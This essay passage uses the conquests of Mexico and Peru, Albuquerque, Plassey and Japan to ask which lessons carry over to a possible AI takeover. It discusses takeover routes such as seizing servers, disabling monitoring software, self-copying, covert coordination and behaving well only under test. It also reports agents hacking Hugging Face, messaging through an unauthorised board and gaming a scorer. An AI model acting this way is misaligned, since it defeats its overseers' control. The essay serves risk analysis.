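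Barnett's best supporting evidence came from Africa. Many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas, he wrote, yet Europeans could not conquer them until the late nineteenth century. He attributed this to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases, and noted that Europeans needed quinine to protect themselves from malaria.

Kokotajlo replied that this evidence might help his own case. If sickness kept the Europeans out of Africa, then their technology and experience had not really failed there. If they had stayed healthy and still lost, the American conquests would look more like a fluke. Africa is a poor test for either side because it differed from the Americas in two ways. Africans had the immunity that Native Americans lacked, and Europeans had no protection against the local diseases.

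Barnett also claimed that the Old World diseases were already "endemic", or constantly present, when Cortés and Pizarro arrived. This is wrong for smallpox in Mexico, because the disease reached the coast about a year after Cortés did. The claim is also doubtful for Peru.

Kokotajlo soon noticed the problem with the dates himself. He pointed out that Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and Moctezuma had died before smallpox reached the Aztecs. People also treated Cortés much the same before and after the epidemic. But the dates only partly support Kokotajlo's argument, because the Spaniards also suffered their worst defeat before the epidemic.

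### Ten thousand to one

Kokotajlo also argued that his conclusion would change little even if Barnett was right about the importance of disease. If disease removed 90% of the strength of a region 10,000 times the size of the force that took it over, the force would still have faced odds of 1,000 to 1. He found that almost as remarkable.

Barnett answered that a society that has lost 90% of its people has more or less ceased to exist, because its chain of command has collapsed. Another reader, Alexis, suggested that Barnett meant such a society loses at least 99.9% of its power. Both men agreed that this was a fair summary. The table applies several possible losses, including two estimates of the death toll in 1520, to the same starting odds.

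| Loss of strength | Odds remaining from 10,000 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 30% (McCaa's rough estimate of deaths) | 7,000 to 1 |
| 40% (Hassig's figure) | 6,000 to 1 |
| 90% (Kokotajlo's upper limit) | 1,000 to 1 |
| 99.9% (Barnett's view, as Alexis put it) | 10 to 1 |

At odds of 10 to 1, the Spaniards' success is much easier to explain, because small armies with better weapons and some local help have often beaten larger ones. So the argument depends on whether the Aztecs lost a far larger share of their power than of their population.

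Barnett gave several reasons why they might have. An outside enemy tends to unite people, but a disease comes from within and may divide them. The Aztecs did not know what caused the disease, so they may have blamed one another. Many survivors would also have been too ill to work or fight. He mentioned the plague that struck Athens during its war with Sparta and arguably caused Athens to lose.

The siege suggests that the Aztecs had lost far less than 99.9% of their power. The Mexica quickly replaced Cuitlahua and then held out for almost three months, which they probably could not have done if their chain of command had collapsed. Barnett's general point is still good, because the epidemic weakened the empire in ways that the death toll does not capture, for example by killing rulers.

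The starting figure also has problems. Kokotajlo did not say how he reached 10,000 to 1, but 500 Spaniards against an empire of five million people would give that ratio, which would mean comparing soldiers with a whole population. His own comparison of troops was about 1,000 to 1, and from there a 99.9% loss would leave the two sides equal. Neither ratio includes Cortés's allies, who did most of the fighting. Smallpox struck them too, as Kokotajlo pointed out, so without the epidemic many of the additional warriors would have fought for Cortés.

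Kokotajlo proposed testing Barnett's theory on the Black Death, which killed a comparable share of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. If disease was the main cause, small bands of outsiders should have taken over large regions of Europe, and he predicted that they mostly had not. The test is sensible, but Europe's neighbours were dying of the same plague, and no outsiders arrived who were immune to it, as most of the Spaniards in Mexico were to smallpox.

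### The caveat

Barnett's criticism persuaded Kokotajlo to add a caveat to the essay. He now claimed that a small force could conquer a large region "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He did not think this weakened the argument much, because civil wars, rebellions and wars between states are common, and any of them can make local factions willing to join an outsider.

Barnett thought the new version was close to a tautology, because hardly anyone would be surprised that somebody can take over a society in complete disarray. He also doubted that advanced AI would arrive in such a society unless something else had already gone badly wrong, in which case people should worry about that first. Kokotajlo said he was close to accepting this criticism and that the exchange had made him less confident in his conclusion.

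He later withdrew the caveat in a note at the top of the essay, writing that he had since read "three giant history books" and that his original claims were correct. He said one was *1493* by Charles Mann, which Barnett had also cited on the importance of disease. Another was about the Portuguese, but he could not remember its title.

The caveat combined disease with political division. Kokotajlo had good reasons to give disease a smaller role, but by dropping the caveat he also removed the condition the Spaniards needed most, divided opponents. When Cortés landed, however, central Mexico was a working empire with many enemies, not a region in "complete disarray", as Barnett's charge of tautology assumed. A better claim would have been that a small force can take over a large region if powerful local groups want help against their rulers.

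### Predictions before reading

The first of the three books was Prescott's account of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, published in two parts in the 1840s. Before reading its 1,400 pages, Kokotajlo posted predictions about what he would find, with a probability for most of them. He did this to avoid interpreting whatever he learned as support for what he already believed. Afterwards he scored the predictions, nine of which are listed in the table.

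| Prediction | Confidence | Kokotajlo's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from disease among Cortés's allies and enemies were within a factor of ten | 80% | Yes, though Prescott gave no figures |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes |
| There would be evidence that disease later helped the Spaniards keep control | 60% | Between unclear and no |
| Cortés knew more than Aztec leaders about earlier contacts with Europeans | 90% | Probably yes |
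| The Aztecs understood Spanish fighting less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs had a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Steel armour mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No, horses came first |
| Pizarro based his strategy on Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes |
| The Incas knew nothing about the fall of the Aztecs | 50% | Yes |

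If his percentages were accurate, about six of these nine predictions should have come true. By his own count, six did or probably did. He also admitted that some things surprised him, such as how closely the Aztecs had watched Cortés from the moment he arrived and how much the brigantines mattered in the siege.

This is more than most people do to test an analogy, but the test was lenient. One reader complained that the criteria for settling the predictions were vague, though better than nothing. Several of the predictions were also about what Kokotajlo would conclude. For example, he predicted he would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of success without disease, so his own opinion decides whether he was right.

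A second reader objected to Kokotajlo's choice of Prescott's book, saying that historians of Prescott's time wrote with little awareness of their own point of view, and recommended newer works by Restall and others. Kokotajlo looked at a summary of the suggested books and replied that they were arguably more tendentious than Prescott's, since Prescott was at least mainly trying to recount events. The reader answered that anyone who recounts events has to choose which ones to include, and that the modern historians were open about how they chose.

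The reader's objection matters most for the predictions about cunning. Prescott mostly followed Spanish chroniclers, so his book is poor evidence of whether the Spaniards were more cunning. The book may also have affected the answer about disease. Kokotajlo reasoned that Cortés had ruled all of Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, but Brooks and Townsend doubt that he was in control that winter. The predictions about what the Incas and Pizarro knew are safer, because the evidence for them doesn't depend on Prescott's admiration for Cortés.

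The two also disagreed about the word "conquest". The reader argued that the Spaniards had not really conquered the Americas in Cortés's time, because they did not control most of the people until much later. Kokotajlo replied that control mattered less to him than the "window of opportunity" for resistance. In his view, a people has lost once it no longer has a realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. This definition is useful for thinking about AI, but it makes a conquest hard to date, because it requires judging when resistance could no longer have succeeded. In Peru, for example, Manco Inca came close to retaking Cusco in 1536, three years after Pizarro entered it.

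### Afonso, the case without disease

Disease might explain the conquests of Mexico and Peru, so Kokotajlo needed a similar conquest in which it played no part. He believed Afonso de Albuquerque provided one. He had not heard of Afonso until the morning he started writing. He wanted a third example, guessed that somebody else had done something similar at around the same time, and found Afonso by searching. His guess was correct, but searching for successful conquerors leaves out those who tried and failed.

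The Portuguese first sailed around Africa into the Indian Ocean only eight years before Afonso helped his king plan the campaign in 1506. They wanted to join the ocean's rich trade and seize ports from which they could shut others out. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His enemies normally outnumbered him, and in several battles they also had more cannon and gunpowder. Like Cortés, he found local allies, but no plague or civil war helped him.

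Kokotajlo overstated Afonso's success when he wrote that Afonso completed the plan by 1513. Afonso took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but his attack on Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. The failure at Aden left the plan incomplete, because merchants could still send spices through the Red Sea.

Barnett's main reply was that Afonso had conquered trading ports, not civilisations. Kokotajlo asked what difference that made. He argued that Malacca was a city-state whose population and army were far larger than Afonso's force, and that its capture showed the size of an army to be a poor guide to who will win. He is right about battles, but a force that holds a port can rely on its ships for food, reinforcements and escape, and the states inland can decide that the port is not worth retaking. Pizarro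 had to control millions of people in the mountains, and Afonso never attempted anything like it.

The ships may also have given Afonso a larger advantage than Kokotajlo assumed. One commenter on the essay wrote that a single ship could carry as much cargo as about 4,000 horses, so whoever controlled the water could starve a garrison. The same commenter thought that Portuguese ships could sail against the monsoon while local fleets had to wait for the winds to change. This puzzled Kokotajlo, because that type of sail had existed in the Mediterranean for centuries and he could not see why it would not have reached the Indian Ocean sooner. Another reader quoted a military historian who thought Portuguese warships were practically unbeatable in the region because of their construction.

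The same historian considered the European advantage in the Americas enormous. He thought any one of germs, steel, horses, ships or disciplined formations would probably have been enough. That goes too far, because weapons alone were clearly not enough in Florida or southern Chile. But a large advantage would still challenge Kokotajlo's second premise. If the conquistadors' advantage was very large, their success is little evidence that an AI with a small advantage could take over.

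The battle of Plassey in 1757, which Kokotajlo mentioned only in the comments, may be his better example of a conquest without an epidemic. The East India Company, a British trading firm, defeated a much larger army there and gained its first major territory in India. Another reader added that the Company's commander, Robert Clive, had persuaded the head of the opposing army to change sides with many of his troops. Unlike Afonso, the Company went on to rule a large inland population. But Plassey came more than two centuries after Cortés, and the Company took about another hundred years to dominate India, so the battle is a weaker precedent for a rapid takeover than Mexico or Peru.

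### Later versions of the argument

The essay influenced how people in AI safety talked about takeover. An editor who promoted it wrote that others were already using these examples informally and would now have something to refer to. Barnett summarised it for an AI safety newsletter and added his objection about disease. In his later review, Kokotajlo said several people at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety research, had told him the essay was useful. He still stood by it and thought Barnett's criticism had turned out to be mostly wrong.

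Some accounts of AI takeover give a large role to bargaining with people. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, discussed this with Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He listed several ways AI systems could gain power, including cyberattacks, control of robots, and bargains with human factions. AI systems might offer technology to countries that cooperated with them, much as the Spaniards' weapons attracted the Tlaxcalans. Shulman suggested assuming that such systems would be at least as good at politics as effective human politicians, then asking how much influence that would give them.

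But Shulman put more weight on computer security than on alliances. AI systems that gained control of the servers they run on could disable the software that people use to monitor and correct them. People might think all was well and go on building robots and weapons for systems they no longer controlled. The decisive moment would then come before any open conflict, perhaps without anyone noticing, whereas Moctezuma knew that Cortés was coming.

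By October 2026 the comparison had reached a wider audience. Patel introduced his interview with the military historian Si Sheppard by objecting that people treat AI takeover as "some crazy, unprecedented sci-fi outcome". He said it would not be the first time that an alien force with poorly understood motives used better technology and "diplomatic cunning" to take over a much larger society. Kokotajlo had named the same two advantages in 2020. Most of the interview was about the history, and it also covered a version of his puzzle about disunity, the question of why Mughal India could not play its European visitors off against one another.

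Patel also said the conquistadors won battles while outnumbered 100 or even 1,000 to 1. That may be fair for Cajamarca, but it is true at Tenochtitlan only if we don't count their allies.

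## Which parts of the history carry over to AI?

When Patel says that an AI takeover would not be unprecedented, he could mean that a small force can sometimes take over a large society or, more boldly, that an AI takeover is likely. The conquest of Mexico is good evidence for the first claim, but the second needs much more support than one historical example.

### A possible event and a likely one

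One sound example is enough to prove that a takeover can succeed without starting with more power than everyone else combined. If that much power were always required, Cortés and Pizarro would have failed however lucky they were. So even a historian who thought Cortés had only a 2% chance of success could accept this modest claim.

The example also holds even though Cortés's allies made up nearly all of the winning army. Spain ended up ruling those allies as well as the Mexica, although that took decades.

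However, the Spanish conquest involved people overcoming other people. It refutes a general rule about conquest, but it doesn't prove that an AI could do the same. For that, the causes of the Spanish victory would need equivalents in AI.

The bolder claim also needs a base rate. For Spanish expeditions, that rate depends heavily on which failures we count. For AI, there is no record of takeover attempts, so any figure is a guess.

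The need for luck is less reassuring if there are many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 64%, even though each attempt would need a lot of luck to succeed.

But attempts are rarely independent, because a failure can alert the defenders. The table starts with the same 5% chance and changes only how the attempts are related.

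| How the attempts are related | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 64% |
| Each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 36% |
| Each failure halves the next attempt's chance | 10% |
| One hidden weakness decides them all | 5% |

If each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, later attempts add almost nothing, and the total chance stays below 10% however many there are. In the last row, there is a 5% chance that the defences have a flaw any attempt would exploit, and otherwise they are secure, so twenty attempts carry no more risk than one.

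Attackers can learn from failures too. Also, if people shut down every AI system they catch misbehaving, the systems left running will be a mixture of those that behave well and those that nobody caught. A long series of visible failures could therefore make people safer, or just remove the clumsiest systems.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls the attack "a warning shot", but also reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The attack wasn't a failed takeover, because the agents were trying to do well on a test. But it suggests that a warning reduces later risk only if people know what to fix. Moctezuma had men watching the sea after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, but he still let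 Cortés into his capital two years later.

### What would have to be true of AI

Each cause of the Spanish victory applies to AI only under certain conditions.

| Cause in Mexico | What would have to be true of AI |
|---|---|
| Steel, horses, guns and ships | An AI can do something important that its opponents and their own AI systems cannot do or quickly copy |
| Smallpox | Something cripples the human defenders without crippling the AI or the people it depends on |
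| Tlaxcala and the other allies | Powerful groups expect to gain from an AI's help and underestimate the risk |
| Caribbean experience | The AI can predict what people will do better than they can predict what it will do |
| Ships from Cuba and Spain | The AI can keep getting computing power, electricity and repairs during a conflict |

The Aztecs had nothing like a horse or a steel sword. People defending themselves against an AI could be better off, because they might control other AI systems that were nearly as good. Kokotajlo expected this, but argued that one AI system with only a small advantage might still take over a world full of other AI systems, most of them under human control.

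Mexico only weakly supports that argument. The Spanish weapons were different in kind from the local ones, and when Cortés faced Spaniards with the same weapons, he won mainly by bribing them. Afonso de Albuquerque is a closer match because his enemies had cannon too, but he took ports rather than a large inland society. But an AI could probably use a small lead faster than Cortés could. He had to wait months for ships to bring more horses, whereas a program can be copied to thousands of machines within hours.

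### A disease that spares the attacker

An AI can't catch smallpox, so it would be even safer from disease than the Spaniards were. But the epidemic of 1520 also killed many of Cortés's allies, and he was fortunate that the alliance survived. A pandemic would similarly do serious harm to an AI that still relied on people to run power stations and make computer chips.

Barnett may be right to worry about AI systems creating pandemics, but we can learn little from the conquest about how likely that is, because the Spaniards did not plan the outbreak. An AI that released a disease deliberately would be using a weapon, and the result would depend on its knowledge of biology and on modern medicine.

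AI systems could also have weaknesses that people do not share. A long power cut would stop many of them, and an attack that works against one copy of a program may work against every other copy, much as a disease can spread through a population with no immunity.

### Would human groups take its side?

Tlaxcala was losing a war and could not get Spanish weapons without making a deal with the Spaniards. Governments and companies today have rivals too, but they can buy AI from several developers and tell it what to do. An AI that wanted something in return would have little to bargain with if another AI would do the same job on command.

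The usual reply is that people might not realise they were making a bargain. The rulers of Tlaxcala misjudged what the Spaniards wanted, but they knew the Spaniards had their own aims. Someone who takes advice from an AI may think of it as a tool and let it make more and more decisions because its advice is good. Competition also pushes governments to accept such help, since one that refuses may fall behind.

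The Tlaxcalans saw the Mexica as a greater danger than a few hundred Spaniards. Two hostile governments could likewise each see the other as a greater danger than an AI, so people might not unite against it just because they are all human. The governments could, however, learn from what later happened to Tlaxcala.

Kokotajlo thought the conquistadors' advantage in diplomacy was as important as their weapons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill, persuasion, by comparing AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate some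 of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come mainly from how much information they gave. They wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost immediately, while the human debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, debaters with extra coaching did equally well. This advantage is not quite the cunning Kokotajlo had in mind. Fast, detailed messages may work well in a 14-minute chat but less well on a government, which can take weeks to decide and ask other people to check the facts.

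More worryingly, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people were largely unable to tell true claims from false ones, and that both had about the same effect on their opinions. Cortés similarly benefited from his allies' ignorance when he apparently kept quiet about how little gunpowder he had. An AI adviser could exploit the same weakness if people had no independent way to check what it told them.

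But the effects faded. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. The participants were strangers who had agreed to chat online, and the most they could give away was £1. The experiments therefore don't show that an AI could win over a government or hold a coalition together after a defeat, as Cortés had to do in July 1520. The Tlaxcalans also judged Cortés by more than his words, because they had fought his men for three weeks.

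### Would AI systems stay united?

Cortés also needed his own men to cooperate, and they often quarrelled. Kokotajlo expected AI systems to coordinate well, even while competing with one another. Some evidence now suggests that they can coordinate without permission. In August, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated.

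These agents had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Most ran on the same model, and they were working on similar tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that the most common reason agents joined the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The incident doesn't show that systems from rival companies would cooperate, or that agents would stay united once they had power to divide among themselves. The Spaniards in Peru held together well enough to win but later fought a civil war over the spoils. The investigation also did not examine how well the safeguards worked, so we can't infer from it how easily people could stop a similar group.

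### Experience, testing and the histories of Mexico

Kokotajlo acknowledged that no AI has taken over a world before, but suggested that greater intelligence might make up for this lack of experience. That is possible, but the conquistadors are not evidence for it. By his own account, they did well because they had spent decades dealing with unfamiliar societies, not because they were cleverer than the people they met.

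People today can also read about Cortés, which Moctezuma and Atahualpa could not, and this removes one of the Spaniards' main advantages. But AI systems learn from large amounts of text, including history, so an AI could know the story at least as well as the people it was trying to deceive.

Testing gives people a larger advantage. Moctezuma had to send painters to the coast to record what the Spaniards looked like. Kokotajlo once imagined that the Aztecs had instead spent twenty years in Spain and the Caribbean as invisible observers. He thought they would probably have defeated Cortés and much larger later invasions, and that a conquest would have taken centuries if it had happened at all. AI developers are in a somewhat similar position because they can run a system thousands of times in invented situations before they release it.

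However, Kokotajlo's observers were invisible, whereas an AI might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Developers also keep changing their systems, so what they learned from one version may not apply to the next. Testing helps most if behaviour in a test is a good guide to behaviour elsewhere, and we can't learn from the history of Mexico whether it is.

People also build AI systems and choose how to train them, whereas no Aztec had any influence over what Cortés wanted. If developers could reliably give their systems harmless aims, there would be no hostile newcomer and the comparison would fail. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that they can do this reliably yet, since OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company. However, an agent that breaks rules to pass a test is very different from one that wants to rule people.

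### Reinforcements and the off switch

The conquistadors had an empire behind them. Kokotajlo argued that this made little difference because they mostly finished their conquests without support from home. He added that claiming to represent a great king may have helped them get a hearing. But he understates how much Cortés depended on the ships that arrived before the siege of Tenochtitlan.

The Mexica could not attack Cuba, where many of the Spanish ships came from. An AI would have no home country to send help. It could make copies of itself, but each copy would need a computer. People own the computers and the power stations that run them, and can enter a data centre and turn it off.

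But people might fail to shut an AI down. It might copy itself to stolen or rented computers that nobody was watching. It might also interfere with the software used to monitor it, as Shulman suggested, so that people saw no reason to turn anything off. And if hospitals, banks or armies relied on the system, people would hesitate to shut it down because doing so could cause serious harm.

The Mexica had something like an off switch, because the Spaniards living in Moctezuma's city depended on them for food. When the Mexica cut off the food in June 1520, they nearly destroyed the Spaniards. But they did this only after Alvarado's massacre, and by then the Spaniards had been in the city for more than seven months. Enough Spaniards escaped to come back with a larger army.

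An off switch therefore offers less protection than it first appears to, because it makes takeover harder only if somebody notices the danger and has the authority and will to act. Even so, the Aztecs had far less protection against Spain itself.

### Japan had a warning

Japan is the best example of a country that learned about a stronger outsider in time. In 1825 its military government, the shogunate, ordered local lords to drive away Western ships on sight. It withdrew the order in 1842, the year Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, because provoking such ships had become too dangerous. In 1846 the American naval officer James Biddle sailed into Edo Bay, now Tokyo Bay, with two warships and more than a hundred cannon. He left without a trade agreement, but his visit alarmed the authorities.

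When Matthew Perry came to demand a treaty in 1853, the shogun's government had known for more than a month that his squadron was on its way. Japan still could not send him away, because it had no navy that could stop him, and hardly any Japanese had direct experience of Westerners. But Japanese officials, unlike Atahualpa, had an earlier example to learn from. They knew what had happened to China, so they could see the danger of a war and agreed to a limited treaty the following year.

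Kokotajlo was wrong to write that Japan modernised without a change of regime. The shogun's government fell in 1868, after opponents attacked it partly for giving in to foreigners. Several lords had bought Western weapons by then, and the war that followed could have given a foreign power the kind of opening that Cortés found in Mexico. Japan also had to accept treaties that limited its control over tariffs and foreign residents, and took decades to get rid of them.

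The Japanese case suggests that an outsider's early, incomplete failure can help defenders, as Biddle's did. But Japan could also satisfy Perry's government with limited concessions on trade and ports. If an AI wanted complete control, concessions would strengthen it without satisfying it.

Japan's solution might also be dangerous to copy unless people can stay in control of the AI they use. Japan bought foreign ships and guns, hired foreign instructors and learned to make the weapons itself. Its use of British guns did not give Britain control over its soldiers. But a country that relied on one AI to defend itself against another might give the AI it relied on the power to take over.

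### When is a takeover complete?

How fast the conquest was depends on when we start counting. Tenochtitlan fell 29 years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic, but only about four years after the first Spanish expedition to Mexico and a little over two after Cortés landed. The Mexica could make little use of the years after 1492 because they seem to have known little about events in the Caribbean. People have been discussing a possible AI takeover for years, so they could make more use of the time before one.

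The date the conquest ended is more disputed. Patel says Cortés conquered the empire within two and a half years. Restall calls the idea that the conquest ended quickly the "myth of completion". According to SuperSummary's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, a letter from Cortés shows that the Spaniards were still plundering, fortifying their positions and relying on Indigenous allies a year after Tenochtitlan fell. Many Indigenous communities governed themselves to some extent under Spanish rule, and some groups resisted into modern times.

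Restall also argues that the Spaniards had a reason to call the conquest complete. They believed God wanted them to civilise the Americas, so their rule was supposed to be peaceful. Many Indigenous people saw that rule as a long invasion, which they sometimes resisted and sometimes accommodated.

Kokotajlo preferred to ask when it became too late to resist effectively, because he worried that people might have only a short time after the first human-level AI to make such systems safe. They could learn and adapt if they had decades, but would need to be ready beforehand if they had only a year.

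The two views are compatible, and some of Restall's evidence supports both. He notes that colonial revolts were usually local, which made them relatively easy to put down. So resistance could continue for centuries without threatening Spanish rule as a whole. The Inca state at Vilcabamba, for example, lasted until 1572, but by then it had no realistic chance of removing the Spaniards from Peru.

It is much harder to say when the window closed. For the Mexica it probably closed when they surrendered in August 1521. Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco still had far more soldiers in the region than the Spaniards, who numbered about a thousand, and together the two states could probably have destroyed the Spanish force. But they had just won a war with Spanish help and had little reason to attack. By the time they understood what Spanish rule would mean, more Spaniards had arrived and epidemics had weakened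 their own states. Their best chance to resist came while they still saw the Spaniards as useful partners. This is the strongest reason to prefer Kokotajlo's definition to one based on visible control, although people living through a conflict with an AI might not be able to tell that the window was closing.

The Spaniards let local communities run many of their own affairs, as Restall notes, because they needed the communities' food and labour. An AI that depended on human workers might have the same reason to leave people some independence, and those workers might be able to bargain with it or refuse to help. That reason would disappear if machines could replace the workers, so the slow, incomplete spread of Spanish rule is reassuring only for as long as an AI would need people.
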